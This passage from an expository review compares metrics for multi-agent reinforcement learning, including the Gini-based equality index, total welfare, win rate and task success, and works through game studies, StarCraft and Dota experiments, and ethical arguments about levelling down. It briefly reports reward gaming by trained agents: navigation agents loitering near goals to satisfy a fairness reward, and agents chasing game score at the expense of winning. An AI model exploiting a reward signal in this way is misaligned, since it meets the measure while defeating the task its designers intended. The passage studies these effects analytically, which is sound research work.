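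A drawback of adding up the whole series is that it mixes games played before and after the tool was introduced. In Cleanup, the channel was active for 16 of the 20 games and the hints for only 11. If the two members of each pair earned the same, the published averages imply an index of about 0.55 for the games with the channel and 0.51 for those with the hints. By that estimate, the hints reduced equality at least as much as the channel while they were in use, and they score higher in the table because they started later. With only three series per condition, it is uncertain which tool reduced equality more, but the fall from 0.937 is far larger than the variation between series.

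### How a collapsed group can look equal

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves the Gini coefficient unchanged. A group of four agents that earn 1 each and a group of four that earn 100 each both have an equality index of 1. The index therefore doesn't measure how well a group did, and an experiment with human players shows how misleading this can be.

*Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) describes an online game in which groups of four people shared a pool of 200 units. In each round, every player received some units from the pool according to a rule, decided how many to return, and kept the rest as surplus. Returned units grew by 40 per cent, but the pool could not rise above 200 or recover once empty. Each player did best in the short run by keeping everything, but the group could go on earning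 only if players returned enough. Games lasted up to 40 rounds. The players did not know this number, and their bonus depended on their surplus up to a randomly chosen round, so they had little reason to plan for the end.

The first experiment had 160 groups, with 40 under each of four rules. The equal rule split the whole pool evenly. The proportional rule split it according to what each player had returned in the previous round, and the mixed rule averaged the two. Under the fourth rule, an AI planner set the split, using a neural network that the researchers had trained to maximise total surplus in simulated games with artificial players that imitated human ones.

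| Rule | Total surplus | Gini of surplus | Games that lasted 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | lowest | about 0.1 | 5%, with all four players |
| Mixed | low | about 0.1 | 30%, with all four players |
| Proportional | highest of the fixed rules | just under 0.4 | 60%, never with all four players |
| AI planner | about 150% above proportional | just over 0.2 | 65%, just over half of them with all four players |

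Under the equal rule, a player who returned nothing received as much in the next round as one who returned everything, and the pool usually emptied quickly. Under the proportional rule, a player who returned nothing in one round received nothing from then on, and so had nothing to return. Players dropped out one after another, often until a single player had the whole pool. The planner also cut off players who returned nothing, but typically for only one to five rounds, and then drew them back in with a generous offer. It shared the pool more equally when the pool was full.

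The equal rule had a significantly better Gini coefficient than the planner, although 95 per cent of its games collapsed. Koster and colleagues explain that the coefficient is lowest after a collapse "because nobody gets anything". But the coefficient divides by the mean, so small payoffs can be as unequal as large ones. For the coefficient to be low, the payoffs must also be similar in proportion. They probably were under the equal rule, since everyone received identical amounts until the pool ran out and most people kept much of what they received.

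Collapsed games can also distort the relation between surplus and equality. Under the planner, a higher surplus went with less equality in games that ended early (a correlation of 0.81 between surplus and the Gini coefficient), but with more equality in games that lasted (−0.5). Pooling the two sets would average these opposite patterns. Under the proportional rule, a higher surplus went with less equality in both sets.

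A low Gini coefficient is informative when the surplus is also high. The researchers built a simple rule that imitated the planner by giving the equal split a weight of (pool/200)²². This weight is about a third when the pool holds 190 units and practically zero when it is half full, so the rule is proportional until the pool has nearly recovered. In a second experiment, the simple rule matched the planner's surplus with a lower Gini coefficient. In a third, with 80 groups per rule, a retrained planner produced somewhat more surplus, but payoffs were again more equal under the simple rule. Players judged the simple rule fairer and easier to understand, and said they would rather play under it again. In a fourth experiment, groups played three games in a row. Surplus grew from game to game under the retrained planner but fell under the proportional rule, which suggests that the planner's advantage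 did not depend on players being inexperienced.

Simulations on networks show a similar contrast. In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026), each simulated individual had a pool that it shared with its neighbours, and individuals with too few resources could not contribute. Equal sharing drove cooperation and resources to nearly zero. Proportional sharing kept about half the population cooperating, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. A trained planner reached almost full cooperation, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3. The individuals followed a fixed imitation rule, so the result supports the mechanism that Koster and colleagues describe but adds little evidence about how people behave.

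### The levelling-down objection

In ethics, a similar problem is the basis of an argument against valuing equality for its own sake. In his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*, Derek Parfit called it the levelling-down objection. If inequality is bad in itself, a disaster that makes the better-off as badly off as everyone else is an improvement in one respect, even though it benefits nobody. Many people find it absurd to call such a change better in any way. The equality index likewise rises from 0.83 to 1 when payoffs of 10 and 20 become 10 and 10.

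Larry Temkin developed a reply for egalitarians in *Inequality* (1993). Very few egalitarians think that equality is all that matters, so they can say that levelling down is worse overall because of what the better-off lose, but better in one respect because it removes inequality. Temkin also questions the principle the objection depends on, that nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for somebody. Many people think it is bad in one way for the wicked to flourish while the good suffer, even if changing this would benefit no one.

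Parfit preferred the view that inequality does not matter in itself, but that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. On this view, levelling down is not better in any respect. Temkin's reply justifies reporting equality alongside total welfare, but not ranking groups by equality alone. A planner that let the pool collapse would be worse overall on either view.

### Equality of what?

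In his 1979 lecture "Equality of What?", Amartya Sen pointed out that equality in one thing usually means inequality in another. In mixed-motive games, equality could be measured in such things as labour, payoffs before or after gifts, or the share each agent received of what it could have attained.

When agents can give each other rewards, the equality index depends on whether it counts those gifts. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024), agents gave away part of each reward, with more going to those whose actions had helped them, and each gift reduced the giver's reward by the same amount. In a four-agent game of Cleanup, one agent did all the cleaning and ate no apples, and the others gave it part of their rewards. The paper reports an equality index of 0.802, against 0.496 for agents trained to maximise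 the group's reward. If one of four agents has zero reward, the index cannot exceed 0.75, so the 0.802 evidently counts the gifts. The 0.496 is consistent with the paper's description of the other group, in which only two of the four agents earned anything.

Kim and Sycara count only the rewards that come from the task. They argue that gifts are a training signal, and that an agent cleaning all day never receives what it was built to pursue. Whether they are right depends on whether the recipient can use the gift. A cleaner could spend a gift of money, but in these experiments a gift changes the number the recipient learns from without giving it any apples. Counting task rewards alone therefore seems the better default for such systems, with the figure after gifts reported as well.

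Labour needs a measure of its own, because cleaning often costs no reward and so leaves no trace in the payoffs. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* applies its version of the equality index to the number of steps each agent spent cleaning. In its two-agent Cleanup, a pair trained to dislike unequal rewards scored 0.60 for equality of reward but only 0.22 for equality of labour. The authors found that such pairs became more equal mainly because the agent that did not clean left some apples for the other. Pairs trained with the paper's own method scored 0.77 and 0.74, and they also collected more than twice as much. The payoffs alone would have shown that both methods made the rewards more equal, without showing that only one of them usually got both agents to work. (If nobody cleans, the labour index is zero divided by zero, so it cannot describe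 a group of pure free riders.)

The third candidate applies when agents are unequal to begin with. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which prisoner j has a previous conviction and serves five extra years whatever happens. Each payoff is the negative of the years served. The paper rescales each prisoner's payoffs so that the worst possible outcome is 0 and the best is 1. The table adds the raw gap and the usual equality index.

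| Choices | Payoffs of i and j | Gap | Equality index | Rescaled payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1, −6 | 5 | 1.36 | 0.67, 0.67 |
| Only j defects | −3, −5 | 2 | 1.13 | 0, 1 |
| Only i defects | 0, −8 | 8 | 1.50 | 1, 0 |
| Both defect | −2, −7 | 5 | 1.28 | 0.33, 0.33 |

The raw gap is smallest when j exploits i, so j would have a reason to betray i if it wanted equal sentences. The usual equality index is useless here because the totals are negative, which gives the widest gap the highest score. Rescaling the payoffs removes the incentive to exploit by making them equal whenever both prisoners make the same choice. However, an equality measure based on the rescaled payoffs still cannot distinguish mutual cooperation from mutual defection.

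Demir and colleagues tested the idea in training. In one version of Harvest, five agents earned 1.5 per apple and five earned 0.5. Under a standard method that penalises an agent for earning more or less than the others, the low earners stopped moving and the high earners took the remaining apples. Under another, which rewards an agent for keeping its earnings close to the group's average, the low earners used their beams mainly against the high earners, since that narrowed the gap. Modified versions of both methods, which compared rescaled rewards, removed most of this behaviour, and both types of agent harvested with less conflict. In a two-agent coin game, the modified methods led both agents to collect mostly their own coins, which the original methods achieved more slowly or not at all. The modified methods also gave some agents a stronger social incentive than others and used only local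 information, so rescaling may not account for all of the improvement.

The experiments concern what agents should learn from, but the same problem affects what researchers report. If all agents in Harvest gather the same number of apples, the high earners' payoffs are three times those of the low earners. The equality index is then 0.75, even though all the agents behaved identically.

Rescaling has weaknesses too. It takes the initial disadvantage as given, so j's five extra years disappear from the comparison, and someone who thinks those years unjust will want a measure that includes them. The authors compare their approach to progressive taxation, but a progressive tax narrows the gap in what people have, and rescaling does not. The range can also be hard to establish. In the experiments, it runs from the lowest to the highest value that the agent's own rewards, smoothed over time, have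 reached so far in the episode. An agent that others have kept poor throughout therefore has a low maximum and can look successful.

### Equality in each episode and equality on average

Suppose two agents play Cleanup many times, and in each episode one cleans and earns 0 while the other eats and earns 10. The equality index for every episode is 0.5, the lowest value possible for a pair. If the agents swap roles after each episode, each averages 5, and an index based on the averages is 1. If the same agent always cleans, the index is 0.5 whether it is calculated per episode or from the averages.

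When the total payoff is the same in every episode, averaging each agent's payoffs across episodes before computing equality can never make a group look less equal, because the gap between two agents' averages cannot exceed the average gap between them. A longer period therefore tends to raise measured equality, and two papers that use different periods can report different values for the same behaviour. Taking turns within an episode raises the equality index even over a short period, which is how Gallego's policies reached 0.98 in Cleanup.

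The choice of period also matters ethically. If agents can save what they earn, the average over many episodes describes their situation well. But if each episode's payoff has to last until the next, like a day's food, eating well every other day does not make up for going hungry on the days between.

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond used an example involving chance to object to Harsanyi's argument for the sum. Suppose a society can either give a benefit to A for certain or toss a coin to decide whether A or B gets it. Exactly one person benefits either way, so the total is the same. Harsanyi assumed that society should rank prospects by expected utility, which implies that the two options are equally good. Diamond thought the coin toss was clearly better because it gives B a fair chance. If he was right, the fairness of a procedure matters in addition to its outcomes, and an index calculated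 from a single episode's payoffs does not measure that fairness.

One objection is that once the coin has landed for A, the situation is the same as if society had chosen A without a toss, so the reason for tossing the coin seems to apply again. Mark Machina answered in 1989 with the example of a mother who tosses a coin to decide which of two children gets a treat. She can refuse the loser's request for another toss because both children have already had their chance, and whether the outcome was fair depends partly on what happened before it.

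Identical agents start training with equal prospects, but small accidents often push one of them into cleaning, and it then cleans in every later episode. In Kong and colleagues' experiments, different agents took the roles in different training runs, so the paper plots individual results from one run only. Averaging each agent's payoff across all the runs could have made the agents look equal, although each group had a cleaner that never ate. Equal chances at the start of training are a much weaker form of fairness than taking turns. To distinguish them, researchers need to calculate the index within each run before averaging over runs.

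## Win rate and task success, and how they part from payoffs

Win rate depends only on whether the group wins each episode. A win counts as 1 and any other result as 0, and the win rate is the average over a set of test episodes against a stated opponent. Where there is no opponent, task success applies the same calculation to a stated goal, such as catching a target or resuscitating a patient.

A win rate avoids some problems of the other two measures. Tripling one agent's rewards can reverse a ranking by total welfare, but it doesn't change the result of a battle. Negative payoffs cause no problems either. But a win rate leaves out most of what happened. A team that wins with one survivor gets the same 1 as a team that wins without losses, and the win rate doesn't show whether the same soldier dies first in every victory.

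### Opponents, draws and sampling error

An early StarCraft system shows how much a win rate depends on the opponent. In *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft*, Pang, Liu and colleagues (2018) trained a program to play the full game, in which a single player builds a base and an army. One version sent its army to a fixed list of positions, a second learned where to attack, and a third could do either. Each played 100 games at every difficulty level of the built-in AI. The table gives the win rates at four of the ten levels.

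| Version | Level 2 | Level 5 | Level 7 | Level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed targets | 99% | 95% | 78% | 60% |
| Learned targets | 99% | 39% | 66% | 41% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 93% | 43% |

At level 2 the three versions look equally good. At level 7 the third version does clearly better than the first, but at level 10, where the built-in AI cheats, the first does better than the third. Chance would not readily explain either difference.

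The figures for the second version are low partly because the researchers did not count draws as wins. This version often failed to find the last hidden enemy buildings, so many of its games ended in a draw. Pang and colleagues note that its win rate would still be high if draws counted as wins.

Even with a fixed opponent and fixed rules, a win rate from a limited number of episodes is an estimate. If the true win rate is p and the n episodes are independent, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 100 episodes, this is 5 percentage points when p is 0.5 and 3 points when p is 0.9, so the 95 per cent margins are about ±10 and ±6 points. Two policies that each win about half of 100 episodes have to differ by about 14 points before the difference is unlikely to be chance. Reducing the margin to ±1 point when p is 0.5 would take about 9,600 episodes. The formula fails when a policy wins all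 or none of its episodes, because it then gives an error of zero. A policy that wins none of 100 episodes could still have a true win rate of up to about 3 per cent.

Many published tests are smaller than this. Samvelyan and colleagues paused training every 10,000 steps to play 32 test episodes, and recommended reporting the median of five training runs. With 32 episodes, the margin of error at a win rate of 50 per cent is about 17 percentage points. One of their summary charts shows the number of battles in which a method led all others by at least 1/32, or one extra win. Taking the median of several runs and smoothing the curves reduce the noise, but a lead that small is still weak evidence.

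Running more test episodes does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from differences between training runs. Suppose three runs of the same method win 95, 90 and 20 of their 100 test episodes. The pooled win rate is 68 per cent. Applying the binomial formula to all 300 episodes gives a standard error of less than 3 points, but this covers only the uncertainty about how well these three trained teams play. To estimate how well the method can be expected to work when trained again, the standard error should be calculated from the spread between the three runs, which gives 24 points.

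### Rewards for damage and rewards for winning

Even when all agents share one reward, the reward and the win rate can rank policies differently. The usual StarCraft reward shows why. By default, the benchmark's code gives the team 1 point for each hit point of damage it deals, 10 for each enemy it kills and 200 for winning, then rescales these points so that the maximum return is about 20.

Suppose ten enemies have 1,000 hit points in all. A team can earn at most 1,000 + 100 + 200 = 1,300 points, so each point is worth 20/1,300 after rescaling. Policy D always deals 95 per cent of the damage and kills nine enemies, but the tenth survives and wins the battle. Policy E wins half its battles. In the other half, it deals 30 per cent of the damage and kills none of the enemies.

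| | Damage | Kills | Win bonus | Points | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, every battle | 950 | 90 | 0 | 1,040 | 16.0 |
| E, battles won | 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 1,300 | 20.0 |
| E, battles lost | 300 | 0 | 0 | 300 | 4.6 |

D has a higher average return than E, 16.0 to 12.3, even though E wins 50 per cent of its battles and D wins none. If E's average return from lost battles stayed the same, E would have to win 74 per cent of its battles to match D's return.

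A bigger bonus for winning would help, and in this example any bonus above 680 points makes E score higher than D. But whatever the bonus, a policy that wins rarely enough and otherwise does badly will still score below D. The benchmark also offers a simpler reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The average return is then twice the win rate minus one, so average return and win rate always rank policies in the same order.

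Researchers still use shaped rewards because a reward for the result alone is hard to learn from. In the 2018 experiments on the full game, rewarding only wins and losses worked well at low difficulty but relatively poorly at level 7. Pang and colleagues also tried training on the game's own score, and found that score and win rate were "sometimes not in a proportional relationship", especially at low difficulty. An agent trying to raise its score could pass up an attack on the enemy base and miss its best chance to win. Samvelyan and colleagues recommend the shaped reward for training but compare methods by win rate, so that flaws in the reward at least do not affect how the methods are scored.

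Some researchers prefer return to win rate. In *Trajectory-Class-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Na, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested teams of five in battles whose units were drawn at random from three or four fixed combinations. A team earned 200 points for winning and 10 for each kill, lost 5 for each of its own units that died, and earned nothing for damage. They argue that a team could reach a high win rate by specialising in some combinations, so a high win rate would not show that it had learned to handle all of them.

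The concern is reasonable, but using return only partly addresses it. Suppose there are five enemies and three combinations, ignoring deductions for lost units. A specialist that wins every battle with one combination and kills nobody in the others wins 33 per cent of battles and averages 83 points. A generalist that wins 30 per cent of battles with every combination and kills three enemies whenever it loses averages 96 points. The generalist has the higher return, as the authors would want. But if the specialist kills four enemies in each battle it loses, its average rises to 110 and it scores higher on both measures. Separate win rates for each combination would show the specialisation directly.

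The paper's own method earned consistently higher returns than its rivals on these tasks, but its win rate, which Na and colleagues report in an appendix, was best or comparable, with a much less distinct gap. A win adds the same 200 points to any team's return, so the part of the advantage that did not come from more wins must have come from kills in battles the team did not win, or from losing fewer of its own units. Whether that counts as better cooperation depends on whether partial success has any value in the task. On standard battles with fixed units, the two measures showed similar trends.

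### A battle in which winning pays nothing

Each StarCraft team above shared a single reward. In Selfish-MMM2, a battle that Li and colleagues adapted in 2024 to study mixed motives, each unit has its own reward. Seven Marines, two Marauders and a Medivac face eight Marines, three Marauders and a Medivac. At each step, a unit's reward is the health and shields lost by the enemies it has just hit, minus a penalty if it dies, with nothing added for winning.

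These rules make self-preservation conflict with the needs of the team. A Marine that draws enemy fire so that the others can win risks the penalty and gets no reward for the victory. Winning also ends its chance to gain more reward, since no enemies remain. The opposing Medivac can also heal units that the team then damages again, so a long battle could yield more reward than a quick victory.

The total payoff is therefore an unreliable guide to how well the team fought, and the reward formula adds another complication. As printed in the paper, it credits a unit with the entire loss of health of each enemy it hit. If three Marines fire at one enemy and remove 18 hit points between them, each earns 18, for a total of 54. If they fire at three different enemies and remove 6 points from each, the total is 18. The same damage would produce three times the total welfare when the units concentrate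 their fire. (The paper's description assigns the reward only to the unit responsible for the attack, so the actual program may divide the credit differently.)

Equality is harder still to interpret. The Medivac heals and cannot attack, as Samvelyan and colleagues explain, so its payoff is zero if it survives and negative if it dies. Even if the other nine units earn the same amount, the equality index is only 0.9, the highest value that any division of the damage can give. If each Marauder deals twice as much damage as each Marine, the index falls to 0.77, although every unit may be doing its job perfectly. If the nine fighting units earn 100 each and the Medivac dies with a penalty of 10, the index is 0.89, so the healer's death lowers it by only about 0.01.

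Li and colleagues achieved the 92.64 per cent win rate mentioned earlier, against the built-in AI, with a method that adjusts each learning step to take account of both individual and group objectives. They compared it with five alternatives:

- agents that learned only from their own rewards
- agents that learned from a collective reward
- a method based on social value orientation, which makes an agent care about how its reward compares with those of others
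- a method that adds social welfare to individual rewards, known as SL
- another method of adjusting the learning steps, known as CGA

SL came second. The paper describes the winner's rate as "23.61 percent more" than SL's, which would put SL at about 69 per cent if the figure is in percentage points, or about 75 per cent if it is a relative increase. The other results appear only as bars in a chart. On either reading, the lead over SL is too large to be explained by sampling error over 100 battles. Differences between training runs are a bigger concern, because the training curves for this game come from only three runs. The authors also chose their method's main setting after comparing win rates in the same battle, which may have given the method some advantage.

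The result is good evidence that the method produces winning teams, which is impressive given that no unit earns anything for winning. But the paper says it aims to align individual and collective interests, and its main comparison covers only collective interests because it doesn't report total welfare or equality for this game. A team could win 92.64 per cent of its battles by sacrificing the same two Marines each time. Listing each unit's average payoff and survival rate would show whether this happens, and the training program already calculates the payoffs.

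OpenAI dealt with a similar tension in OpenAI Five, a system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. It controlled five heroes, each of which earned rewards for things like collecting gold and killing opponents, while the team's aim was to win the match. A setting called "team spirit", τ, determined how much of the reward the heroes shared. If hero i earned ρᵢ and the team's average was ρ̄, the hero learned from

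(1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

OpenAI raised τ towards 1 during training. Starting with a low value gave each hero a clearer signal about its own actions while it was still learning to fight. At τ = 1, all five heroes received the same reward, so none had a reason to compete with its teammates for gold.

Team spirit leaves the total and mean rewards unchanged and multiplies every gap between heroes by 1 − τ. As long as the total is positive, the Gini coefficient of the learning rewards shrinks by the same factor. With τ at 0.5, the payoffs of 30, 20, 10 and 0 from the earlier example become 22.5, 17.5, 12.5 and 7.5, and the coefficient falls from 0.417 to 0.208. With τ at 1, it is zero even if one hero collects all the gold. An equality index calculated from these rewards would reflect the setting OpenAI chose, not how the heroes divided the gold.

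### Task success and the division of work

When every agent on a team receives the same reward, the usual equality index is always 1. Researchers studying fairness in such teams have to measure something else, such as who completed the task or how much work each agent did. Three research groups have reported such measures alongside task success.

Grupen, Selman and Lee (2021), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies*, studied three pursuers chasing one evader. A capture earned 50 points, and every other step subtracted 0.1. The evader moved at speed 1.0, and the researchers gradually slowed the pursuers from 1.2 to 0.4 during training. Any pursuer faster than the evader can catch it alone, but slower ones have to work together.

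Pursuers that were rewarded only for their own captures did no better than if each had simply chased the evader, and their success fell quickly once they were no faster than the evader. Pursuers that shared the reward stayed successful even at half the evader's speed. They did this by having two pursuers herd the evader towards the third, which made most of the captures.

Grupen and colleagues measure fairness by the mutual information between an agent's identity and its contribution to the reward, which is how much knowing the agent's identity tells us about its contribution. Suppose we pick one of the three pursuers at random and ask whether it made the capture. If the same pursuer makes the capture in every episode, the mutual information is 0.92 bits. If all three make captures equally often, it is zero, the fairest score. Only one pursuer needs to make the capture in any episode, so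 this measures fairness over many episodes, as an equality index based on average payoffs does.

The fairness score improves when the team fails more often, because there are fewer captures to show how unequally the roles are divided. If the same pursuer still makes every capture but the team succeeds in only one episode in ten, the mutual information falls from 0.92 bits to 0.05. The researchers report that even the teams with fixed roles scored as fair below a speed of 0.9, and they attribute this to falling success, since "all agents share equitably in failure". Falling success is probably only part of the explanation, because they also report that teams with a shared reward kept up their performance down to a speed of 0.5.

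Forcing all three pursuers to follow the same policy spread captures evenly, but success collapsed at speeds below 0.9 because herding requires the pursuers to do different things. A softer version only penalised pursuers for acting differently from one another. With a moderate penalty, teams stayed fairer than the unconstrained ones and kept their success rate until the speed fell to about 0.7. Fairness therefore reduced success only a little when the pursuers were fast, but a great deal when they were slow. This result is useful, but it comes from one game with three agents, and supporting work doesn't count as a contribution under the fairness measure.

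Success and fairness conflict more clearly in navigation. *Cooperation and Fairness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Aloor, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which each agent had to reach a different goal without colliding with the others. The fairness score is the mean distance travelled divided by the standard deviation of those distances, so a higher score means the agents travelled more similar distances. Groups of three agents trained under four schemes. The first assigned goals at random, the second assigned them to minimise the total distance, the third assigned them to minimise the longest distance any agent had to travel, and the fourth added a reward for fairness to the third. In the tests, the agents chose their own goals. The table gives the median fairness and distance and the mean success over 100 episodes.

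| Training scheme | Fairness, 3 agents | Success, 3 agents | Fairness, 10 agents | Success, 10 agents | Total distance, 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random goals | 1.84 | 87.7% | 1.32 | 79.3% | 13.79 |
| Shortest total distance | 1.86 | 100% | 1.05 | 94.0% | 10.04 |
| Shortest longest trip | 2.11 | 100% | 1.30 | 96.6% | 10.58 |
| The same, with fairness reward | 2.09 | 99.7% | 1.30 | 95.6% | 11.68 |

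With three agents, random goals gave the lowest success and the lowest fairness. With ten, they gave the lowest success but the highest fairness. They were only negligibly fairer than the two fair schemes, but much fairer and much less successful than the scheme for the shortest total distance. Random goals were also fairer and less successful than that scheme with five and seven agents.

One episode with three agents shows how this can happen. Under random goals, the group had a fairness score of 6.50, the highest of the four, but only two of the agents reached a goal. The third travelled about as far as the others without reaching one.

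Low success can also make a group look efficient. In the ten-agent test, an older method called FEN produced a total distance of 7.30, the lowest in the table, but mostly because only 10 per cent of its agents reached a goal and the rest never finished their trips. Its fairness score of 1.07 was slightly higher than that of the scheme that aimed for the shortest total distance, under which 94 per cent of agents arrived.

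In crowded settings, the fairness reward sometimes led agents to loiter near the goals instead of entering them, because travelling further brought their distances closer to those of the others. Aloor and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method. It is a form of levelling down, in which some agents travel further without helping anyone.

"Success" in this study is the share of agents that reach a goal, averaged over episodes. It can differ widely from the share of episodes in which the whole group succeeds. With ten agents and 100 episodes, a rate of 95.6 per cent means that 44 of 1,000 attempts failed. The whole group succeeded in only 56 episodes if each failure happened in a different episode, but in 95 if the failures were concentrated in as few episodes as possible. Whole-group success is the better measure for a task that requires every position to be filled, such as a search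 pattern without gaps.

Both of these studies treat an equal division as fair. In a hospital it may not be, because some staff are better at particular tasks. Ekpo, La and colleagues (2025), in *Skill-Aligned Fairness in Multi-Agent Learning for Collaboration in Healthcare*, built a simulator in which three agents perform chest compressions and rescue breaths on a patient and share a reward for progress. Their measure of fairness combines the Gini coefficient of the number of subtasks each agent completes with one minus the ratio of the skill of the agents who did the work to the skill of the best available agent for each subtask.

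Suppose a team has six subtasks, one expert with a skill of 1 and two assistants with a skill of 0.5 each. If each agent does two subtasks, the workload is equal and its Gini coefficient is 0, but the team uses only 4 out of a possible 6 units of skill, so the mismatch is 0.33. If the expert does all six, the mismatch is 0 and the Gini coefficient is 0.67. The combined score is a weighted average of the two, and lower is better. Equal division scores better if the Gini coefficient has a weight above one third, and having the expert do everything scores better if the weight is lower. Choosing the weight therefore means judging whether overworking the expert is worse than giving patients less skilled care.

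Success rates in this simulator depend heavily on the rules of the task. In one set of tests, chest compressions used no energy, while in another, agents had to rest to recover the energy each compression used, which encouraged them to take turns. The table compares two standard training algorithms, VDN and MAPPO, on teams of specialists.

| Algorithm | Success without energy cost | Success with energy cost |
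|---|---|---|
| VDN | 79% | 78% |
| MAPPO | 2% | 97% |

The energy rule alone determines which algorithm appears to produce the better team. These rates come from four training runs with 100 test episodes each, so sampling error cannot explain such a reversal. Ekpo and colleagues are more cautious about fairness. They conclude that relying on equal workload alone "might lead to task-skill mismatches", and that the field needs better measures of these mismatches.

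*AdaFair-MARL* (2025), a later study that uses the same simulator, reports task success alongside Jain's index of workload. It counts completed tasks as work and excludes waiting and moving. An agent that only walks around the ward for the whole episode therefore has a workload of zero, whereas the navigation study measures workload entirely by distance travelled.

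## When the measures agree

Two measures agree about a pair of policies when they rank the same one higher. A tie on one measure does not contradict the other, but it adds no information. Under several conditions, total welfare, equality and task success cannot contradict each other, usually because equality never changes.

### Conditions for agreement

The simplest case of agreement is a game in which all agents receive the same payoff, since the equality index is then always 1 unless everyone earns zero. The total fully summarizes the payoffs in such a game, though it may still overstate how well the agents cooperate. Garrido-Merchán recommends also pairing agents from different training runs, because agents that learned together may depend on conventions that outsiders do not share.

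A mixed-motive game can meet this condition too, if the agents limit themselves to acting alike. *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) proposes a learning method for symmetric games, in which an agent's payoff does not depend on which agent it is. Each agent estimates only what it would earn if everyone took the same action, and it updates an estimate only after a step in which everyone did. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this leaves two outcomes to compare, 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, so the agents learn to cooperate. The best policy for one agent is then the best for all, and it has the highest total of any policy they can learn. However, agents that must act alike cannot divide labour by having one clean while another eats.

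The measures also cannot conflict if all payoffs grow by the same proportion, because the equality index then stays the same. Four agents that always receive 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the total have an index of 0.75 whether the total is 40 or 400.

When the proportions do change, the effect on equality depends on who gains. In the sorted formula for the Gini coefficient, the k-th lowest payoff has the weight 2k − N − 1. Differentiating the formula shows that a small gain for this agent lowers the coefficient if (2k − N − 1)/N is less than the coefficient's current value, and raises it if it is greater. For the payoffs of 30, 20, 10 and 0 used earlier, the coefficient is 0.417 and the values of (2k − N − 1)/N are 0.75, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.75. A small gain for any agent except the richest therefore improves both total welfare and equality. In a perfectly equal group, a gain for any single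 agent reduces equality.

Random roles have a similar effect to a common payoff, but only on average. If a coin toss before each episode decides which of two agents earns 10 and which earns 0, an index based on their average payoffs approaches 1, as it would for any other pair of payoffs with a positive total. But it does so slowly, averaging about 0.88 after 10 episodes and 0.96 after 100, because one agent has usually earned the 10 more often than the other.

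Even when agents are interchangeable, something has to keep reassigning their roles for the measures to agree. Guo and colleagues mostly used teams of five copies of the same language model, and found that the cleaning tended to fall to fewer and fewer agents. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) includes a direct test for fixed roles. In its Escape Room game, some agents have to work a lever before others can leave through a door. The lever role counts as shared if every agent has a positive average return and the standard deviation of the agents' exit rates is below 0.20. If the same one of three agents always stayed behind, the exit rates would be 0, 1 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.47. If the three took turns, each rate would be 0.67 and the standard deviation would be zero.

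Random roles can also turn a tie on total welfare into a tie on both total welfare and equality. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Suppose each earns 3 if both swerve, and if only one does, that driver earns 2 and the other earns 4. The total is 6 either way. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of safety tests for language models built on two-player games, reports that total welfare often produces this tie under its payoffs, while the payoff of the worse-off player favours mutual cooperation. If a coin toss decides who swerves each time, both drivers average 3, so the two arrangements also tie on equality of average payoffs.

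Task success agrees with total welfare in any single episode if success means reaching a certain total, but over many episodes the success rate and the average total can rank policies differently. Suppose an episode succeeds when the total reaches 50. One policy earns 60 every time, so it always succeeds. Another earns 120 in 60 per cent of episodes and 10 in the rest, so it has a higher average, 76, but succeeds less often. The two measures cannot conflict if, for every possible total, one policy is at least as likely as the other to reach it. They also cannot conflict if only two totals are possible, a higher one for success and a lower one for failure.

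Some definitions of success instead set an upper limit on what the agents take. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), a study of whether language models keep public promises, counts a shared resource as sustained if the agents take no more than 3 units each on average. Five agents succeed if they take 15 units or fewer in total, even if they take nothing, and fail if they take 16. If an agent's payoff is the amount it takes, a higher total payoff can never turn failure into success in this game.

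### A public goods game with two players

In a game that Li and colleagues used in 2024, the relation between total welfare and equality can be worked out exactly. Each of two players has a budget b and contributes an amount aᵢ between 0 and b. A host multiplies the contributions by c, which is more than 1 and at most 2, and divides the result equally. Player i's payoff is

b − aᵢ + (c/2)(a₁ + a₂)

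Adding the two payoffs gives a total of 2b + (c − 1)(a₁ + a₂). Subtracting one from the other cancels the budget and the host's payment, so the gap is |a₁ − a₂|. For two players the Gini coefficient is the gap divided by twice the total, and so

Equality index = 1 − |a₁ − a₂| / (2 × total)

The paper gives 3 as the highest possible total, which the players reach when each contributes 1. This implies that b = 1 and c = 1.5. Each unit contributed then lowers the contributor's payoff by 0.25 and raises the other player's by 0.75.

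| Contributions | Payoffs | Total welfare | Equality index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0.75, 1.75 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1.25, 1.25 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 | 3 | 1 |

Mutual free riding is the worst outcome and full contribution is the best, but equality is 1 in both. If only one player contributes, the group is better off than if neither does, but equality falls to its lowest value.

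The measures agree about a small extra contribution only when it comes from the player who has been contributing less, because it then raises the total and narrows the gap. An extra contribution from the other player, or from either player when the two contribute the same, raises the total but widens the gap. So if a pair moves from free riding to full cooperation one player at a time, equality falls from 1 to 0.8 and then returns to 1.

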